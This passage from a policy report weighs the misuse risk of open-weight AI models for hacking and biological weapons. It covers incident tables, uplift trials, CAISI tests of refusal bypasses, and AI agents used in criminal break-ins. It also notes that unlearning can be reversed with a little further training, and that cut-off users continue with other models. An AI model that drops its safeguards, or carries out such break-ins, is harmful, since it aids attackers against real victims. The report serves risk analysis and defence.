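| Flaw in GitLab, a tool for developing software, that affected 12 years of releases | Probably helped to find it | Unknown | Risk of takeover until owners install the fix | Hindustan Times |
| Very weak security keys from eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority | "Possibly" helped to find them, says eMudhra | Unknown | Risk that criminals could impersonate websites | Hindustan Times |
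| Tampered release of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI services | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed users to software that steals credentials | HeadTopics |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | AI agents carried them out | Unknown | Real break-ins, losses unknown | Center for AI Safety |
| Attacks on hundreds of organisations with a tool called ARTEX | Automated the attacks | Unknown | Number of successful attacks unknown | Center for AI Safety |
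| Attack through the update servers of AOMEI, which makes backup software | Unknown | Attackers were active from April to July, before GLM-5.3's weights were public | Servers delivered malicious software | The Daily Dot |
| Attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets | Speculation, without confirmation | Unknown | Extent unclear | Center for AI Safety |

The break-ins at more than 100 companies and the ARTEX attacks matter most for the argument about misuse, because in both cases a criminal used AI against real victims on a large scale. Both fit Saxe's forecast of one person directing many agents. But without knowing which models the attackers used, nobody can say whether keeping GLM-5.3 closed would have prevented the attacks.

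It is easy to mistake suspicion for evidence in the case of the refrigeration attack. Researchers at the security company Claroty later used AI to build exploits for the same equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Their demonstration makes it plausible that the attackers used AI too, but doesn't show that they did, because people could attack such equipment without AI.

Researchers reported the AOMEI case in the autumn, which added to the impression of a sudden wave of attacks, but the attackers had been at work since April. Crimes committed with GLM-5.3 in September may likewise not come to light until next year.

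A wave of attacks also hit Japanese and South Korean companies, and Nobuo Miwa, who runs the Japanese security company S&J, compared Japan's situation to "carpet bombing". Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, but he considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide because thieves were robbing it long before they had capable AI.

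### Why more disclosed flaws can be good or bad news

Google's threat researchers found that the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws had doubled during 2026, and they attributed this to AI. Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. These flaws were already in the software before they were disclosed. If defenders find twice as many and owners install the fixes, attackers have fewer left to use, and the rising count is a sign that security is improving.

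If owners update slowly, the same count can mean greater danger, because each disclosure also helps attackers, as Rescorla warned. The count may also rise because programmers are adding flaws faster.

Experts who spoke to Reuters disagreed about which effect would dominate. Prince expected a couple of years in which every week would feel "like the sky is falling". Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, thought the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic ones that criminals would struggle to use. He has seen many reports of flaws found by AI, but mostly in one carefully maintained program. The PHP flaws, however, were easy to exploit once the details leaked. Prince sees attacks on a large part of the web, but he also sells protection against them.

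A fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use could make the situation look better while the harm grows. Suppose that researchers disclose 4,000 flaws in a month and attackers use 80 of them, or 2 per cent. A year later, researchers disclose 8,000 in a month. If attackers still use 80, the share has halved, and defenders have probably removed many flaws with little added harm. If attackers use 120, the share has still fallen, to 1.5 per cent, but victims face 50 per cent more attacks.

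### Measures that would tell them apart

The number of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists is one of the better measures, because defenders' disclosures don't raise it directly. If open-weight models help criminals find flaws that nobody else knows about, it should rise. Better monitoring can also raise it, by catching attacks that investigators would once have missed. VulnCheck counted very few attacks on flaws credited to Anthropic, but that count covers only flaws that a defender found, and the most dangerous flaws are those only attackers have found.

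For flaws that defenders do disclose, a better measure is the time until the first exploit appears. Suppose that half of the machines still at risk install a fix each week. If the first exploit appears after 30 days, about 5 per cent of machines are still exposed. If it appears after one day, about 91 per cent are. Shane Fry, technology chief at RunSafe Security, says that AI is unquestionably shortening attackers' timescale. A company that reports only how many flaws it has fixed could report a record number in a year when its customers became much less safe.

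Losses are the measure closest to what people care about. They include stolen money, ransom payments, days of lost work, exposed records and harm to patients when a hospital's systems fail. They are slow to appear, and victims have reason to hide them. One enormous cryptocurrency theft can exceed a year of smaller crimes combined, so the number of victims is worth tracking alongside the total. Losses caused by precautions should be counted separately. A government that took its website down for a day during the PHP emergency lost a day of service, but that did far less harm than the theft of its records would have done.

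None of these measures shows how much of the harm comes from open weights. Measuring that would require comparing attacks with open models to attacks with closed ones, and the available records are badly skewed towards closed models. Suppose that criminals carry out 60 attacks with closed models and 40 with open ones. Monitoring by developers detects half of the first group, and investigators identify the model in only a tenth of the second. The public record would then contain 30 attacks with closed models and four with open ones. Open models would appear to account for about 12 per cent of the attacks, when their true share was 40 per cent.

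If break-ins doubled in the autumn, a simple comparison with the months before August couldn't show how much of the increase came from Z.ai's release, because other events could also have contributed. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra within days of that release, Glasswing's reports were reaching maintainers throughout the period, and the PHP leak would have caused trouble in any year.

Researchers could get around part of this by sorting known flaws into two groups. The first would contain flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but earlier open-weight models could not, and the second would contain flaws that only closed models can exploit. Progress in closed models should affect both groups, whereas the release of GLM-5.3 should mainly affect the first. If attackers used 2 per cent of the flaws in each group before the release, then 5 per cent of the first and 3 per cent of the second afterwards,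 the first group's share would have risen by two percentage points more than the second's. That difference would be a rough estimate of what the release added.

The estimate would miss flaws that nobody has disclosed and crimes that need no new exploit, which Saxe worries about most. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 on the first group, to find and repair those flaws sooner, so the difference between the groups would reflect its help to both sides. If attackers used fewer flaws in the first group than in the second, that would be the first direct evidence that an open release had helped defenders more than attackers.

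## Biological weapons and the speed of physical defence

Even if the release of GLM-5.3 helps defend software, that would not show that open models help defend people against disease. Nobody can immunise a population overnight, the way a software maker can release a patch. Critics argue that AI shortens only some of the steps in testing, making and delivering a vaccine, and that an outbreak keeps growing during the others.

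In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that scientists can already design some kinds of vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a new virus's genetic code, but that testing, approval, manufacture and especially distribution can't keep pace with the spread. The G7 countries had set a target of producing a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing. Esvelt compared this target with the spread of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it in November 2021. Omicron was unusually contagious, but a deliberate attack might infect many people at the start and so spread faster than a natural outbreak.

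### A hundred days of growth

Suppose an outbreak starts with one infection, and infections double every *d* days with nothing to slow them. After *t* days there are 2^(*t*/*d*) infections. If *d* is five, the number doubles 20 times in 100 days and reaches 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Days until people have protection | Infections, doubling every 5 days | Infections, doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
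| 50 | About 1,000 | 32 |
| 75 | About 33,000 | About 180 |
| 100 | About 1 million | About 1,000 |

Real outbreaks don't keep doubling every five days. Another 100 days at that rate would produce a trillion infections, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Growth slows because people who have recovered are usually immune for a while, which leaves fewer people to infect. Sick people stay at home, frightened people avoid crowds, and governments close schools. People also tend to meet the same relatives and colleagues every day, and before long many of them already have the disease.

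The illustration is too optimistic about defence in other ways. The 100 days begin when scientists sequence the virus, which may have been spreading for weeks by then. They end when a vaccine exists, and most people would have to wait much longer for a dose.

The arithmetic also suggests that AI could help more by speeding up detection, trials and manufacturing than by speeding up vaccine design. If AI cut design from a day to an hour, there would be only about 12 per cent fewer infections when the vaccine arrived. If it helped doctors notice the outbreak 30 days earlier, and every later step also came 30 days earlier, there would be about 98 per cent fewer. Trials and manufacturing take much longer than design, so AI could save more time there, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people stayed well.

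Slowing the spread is as valuable as speeding up the response. If infections double every ten days instead of every five, there are about a thousand times fewer after 100 days, even without a vaccine.

### Esvelt's programme

Esvelt therefore relies less on vaccines than governments do. He pointed out that more than two-thirds of the money requested for America's pandemic plan was for biomedicine. He supports researching vaccines and producing them quickly, but he would put much more effort into delaying an attack, detecting it early and stopping people from infecting each other.

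To delay an attack, he proposes a treaty against experiments that would identify viruses able to cause pandemics, and he would make those responsible for catastrophic accidents liable for the damage. He also wants every company that makes DNA to order to check what its customers are buying. He estimates that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

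For detection, Esvelt proposed that laboratories sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other transport hubs, and look for any sequence that is growing exponentially. This could detect a new disease because laboratories wouldn't need to know in advance what they were looking for. Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. AI could help pick out the few suspicious patterns in the data, but somebody would first have to pay to collect and sequence the samples.

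To protect people, he mainly proposes giving a comfortable, reliable respirator to everyone who keeps food, water, power, policing and healthcare going. He counted just over 10 per cent of Americans in this group, or about 34 million people. At a hypothetical price of $500 each, equipping them would cost $17 billion. Suitable respirators didn't exist when he wrote, though he thought making them required no fundamental advance.

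He also wants buildings to have lamps that kill airborne germs without harming people. He says overhead lamps could remove more than 90 per cent of germs in the air and on surfaces within seconds. The light he favours appears to be safe, but he acknowledges that there are few studies and calls for more before people install it everywhere. Employers would have a reason to pay for such lamps even without an attack, because common infections cost the US economy an estimated $300 billion in 2017. A follow-up, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), kept the emphasis on protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, alongside rapid medical research.

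Respirators and cleaner air don't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If respirators prevent half of those infections, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak still grows. If cleaner air then prevents half of the rest, each person infects 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure depends on knowing which disease is spreading. Such measures are the best reply to the claim that biological defence is hopeless, because they don't require developing a vaccine faster than the outbreak spreads.

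But it gives little support to open release. Cities can install better ventilation and governments can order respirators without having a model's weights. These defences also take years to build, whereas open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months in hacking. If the lag were similar in biology, and a country needed five years to equip its essential workers after a closed model first gained a dangerous ability, that ability would be freely available for about four and a half years before the equipment was ready.

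A short head start like the one that helps a browser maker would therefore do little against biological weapons. A government could instead keep models with dangerous biological abilities closed until the respirators and monitoring were in place. That would fit the danger better than a fixed delay, but it could become a permanent ban if nobody paid for the defences.

### What holds attackers back

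Supporters of open models can reply that attackers still face physical barriers, such as regulated materials and the need for laboratory skill. An attacker whose laboratory work fails may also lose weeks and have to buy more supplies, so unreliable tools are less useful here than they are to criminals who attack computers in bulk and can tolerate many failures.

Esvelt accepts that skill is a barrier but thinks it is falling. He cites research on how quickly advances in biotechnology typically spread from the leading laboratory that makes them. Other laboratories can repeat the work after about one year, undergraduates after about five, and high-school students after 12 or 13. He published his paper in November 2022, before many people used AI chatbots, so his warning doesn't depend on them, though AI might shorten those intervals.

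He also wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, so even people with the necessary skill had no such virus to misuse. If that is still true, the immediate danger is smaller than the growth illustration suggests, but a single discovery could suddenly increase it.

### A test of DNA screening

The clearest biological example of AI helping defenders is in the screening of DNA orders. Suppliers use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and several organisations that work on screening, published a test of this software in *Science*. They used openly available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and the software failed to flag many of the redesigned versions.

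Before publishing, the researchers told the people responsible for the software what they had found, and those people improved it. The programs then caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have worked.

Open tools helped defenders here much as Howard and other supporters of openness expected. Researchers looked for a weakness before an attacker was known to have used it, and because screening is software, suppliers could install the improvement without waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. The researchers also restricted access to the sensitive data, sharing it only with approved applicants.

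Better screening software only helps if suppliers use it. Esvelt noted in 2022 that suppliers outside the industry's screening group were easy to find and presumably did no checks, so universal screening also needs rules or pressure from customers. The remaining 3 per cent matters more than a similar error rate in an email filter, because screening is meant to prevent something that should never happen even once. However, turning an order that gets through into a weapon would still take much more work.

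### Whether models help novices

Two early studies shaped the debate about uplift, and both tested models that are now far out of date. In 2023, Anjali Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues asked volunteers to seek dangerous information from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A copy retrained to remove its safeguards was much more helpful than the original. The study had no group that used only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported that teams planning imaginary attacks with a model did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams without one did.

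Planning on paper is much easier than working in a laboratory, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks, chosen to model skills that have both medical and harmful uses. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which supplies to choose.

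Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In a basic cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

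Participants with AI sent an average of 23 requests a day, so they did not ignore it. But those who used it more did no better in the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That makes sense for work that depends on steady hands and a trained eye. Models also often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would have trouble noticing. So although leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, their scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do with a model's help.

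The trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result also differs from that of a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone.

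A real attacker would face difficulties that the participants didn't. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But an attacker might have more training than these novices, or more time than the trial's eight weeks. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps someone who is already a skilled biologist.

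The trial's biggest limitation is now its age. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download for free, is about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. That closed model is newer than any in the trial, so GLM-5.2 is probably better than the models that made so little difference in 2025. We won't know whether it would make more difference in a laboratory until somebody repeats the trial.

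Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A company that publishes its model's weights can add the same safeguards, but users can remove them.

### What GLM-5.2 will answer

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions in July 2026. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service, whereas the American models had the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

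CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong advice would look dangerous on this test. The results are therefore evidence about safeguards, and only indirectly about uplift.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks, and judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's tasks had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, which may be why it saw no refusals while CAISI saw some. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

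CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The risk from a determined user depends on the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it.

### What monitoring made visible

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described misuse of Claude that the company had disrupted since December 2025, including five case studies in biology. According to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, these involved researchers who used Claude for advanced work that could also have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

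Anthropic cautiously described use that "could support biological weapons development", according to Combs (2026) in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*. Much legitimate research into dangerous diseases would also fit that description. The cases are grounds for suspicion, but they don't establish that anyone was close to having a weapon.

They do point to a different kind of user from the people in Hong and colleagues' trial. Anthropic says its 2025 tests showed that models such as Opus 4 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its safeguards then were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Newer models such as Fable 5 restrict a much wider range of biological questions, according to KEYT. These restrictions will also block some people working on treatments, much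 as the cyber safeguards blocked Hugging Face.

Anthropic could investigate only because these researchers used its service instead of running a model such as GLM-5.2 on their own computers. KEYT quotes Anthropic's claim that AI companies will see threats in real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack" the means to see. Anthropic benefits from this argument, and outsiders can't check how much it missed, but any company that runs a closed service and keeps records can see threats that outsiders can't.

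Monitoring doesn't stop someone who can continue with other tools. Two of Anthropic's cases about conventional weapons illustrate this. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences was also running another model on an internal network. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that worked without it. Anthropic could cut off both users' access to Claude, but not to their other tools. As open-weight models improve at biology, a ban from a closed service will hinder a skilled user less, though it may still give the authorities a warning.

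### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer might be able to publish a model safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering the training data, which means removing documents on chosen subjects before training begins. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, whereas a well-filtered model would have little for anyone to extract, even if they removed its refusals.

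Developers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update to the main report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that people can reverse this by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. They cite evidence that filtering is harder to undo, since somebody has to find the missing material and train the model on it. A specialist could do that, but specialists need the model's help least. Filtering is therefore most promising as protection against novices, who wouldn't know what was missing.

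Filtering dangerous material out of training data seems to work better against complicated harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That is encouraging for biology, where an attacker needs a lot of specialised knowledge. But training sets are so large that some dangerous material will probably remain. If a developer removed 99.9 per cent of a million relevant documents, 1,000 would be left. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well how particular data produce particular abilities, so nobody can say with confidence whether 1,000 would be too many.

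A capable model could also work out some of what it never read, or use documents that a person gave it or that it found online. Filtering would then slow an attacker without stopping them. A very broad filter would be safer, but it would also remove much ordinary medical knowledge.

Filtering suits biology better than computer security, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Most people don't need advanced knowledge of dangerous diseases. A company could publish a filtered model that could still write code, translate documents and analyse attack logs in private. Hugging Face could have used such a model to investigate its break-in.

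LeCun and Zuckerberg want defenders to have the same abilities as attackers or better ones, while a filtered open model withholds the dangerous ability from both. Researchers who needed that ability for vaccines or outbreak detection could use an unfiltered model through restricted access. Vetting them would be easier than vetting everyone who maintains a computer network, because most of this work is done in a limited number of laboratories and public health agencies. Small laboratories in poorer countries could still be left out, as Yadav found with Project Glasswing.

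Filtering also has to happen before a model learns the material, which makes it expensive to add later. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, so thorough filtering would have meant training a new base model. Filtering new models would also do nothing about those people have already downloaded. And if another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering, attackers can use that one instead.
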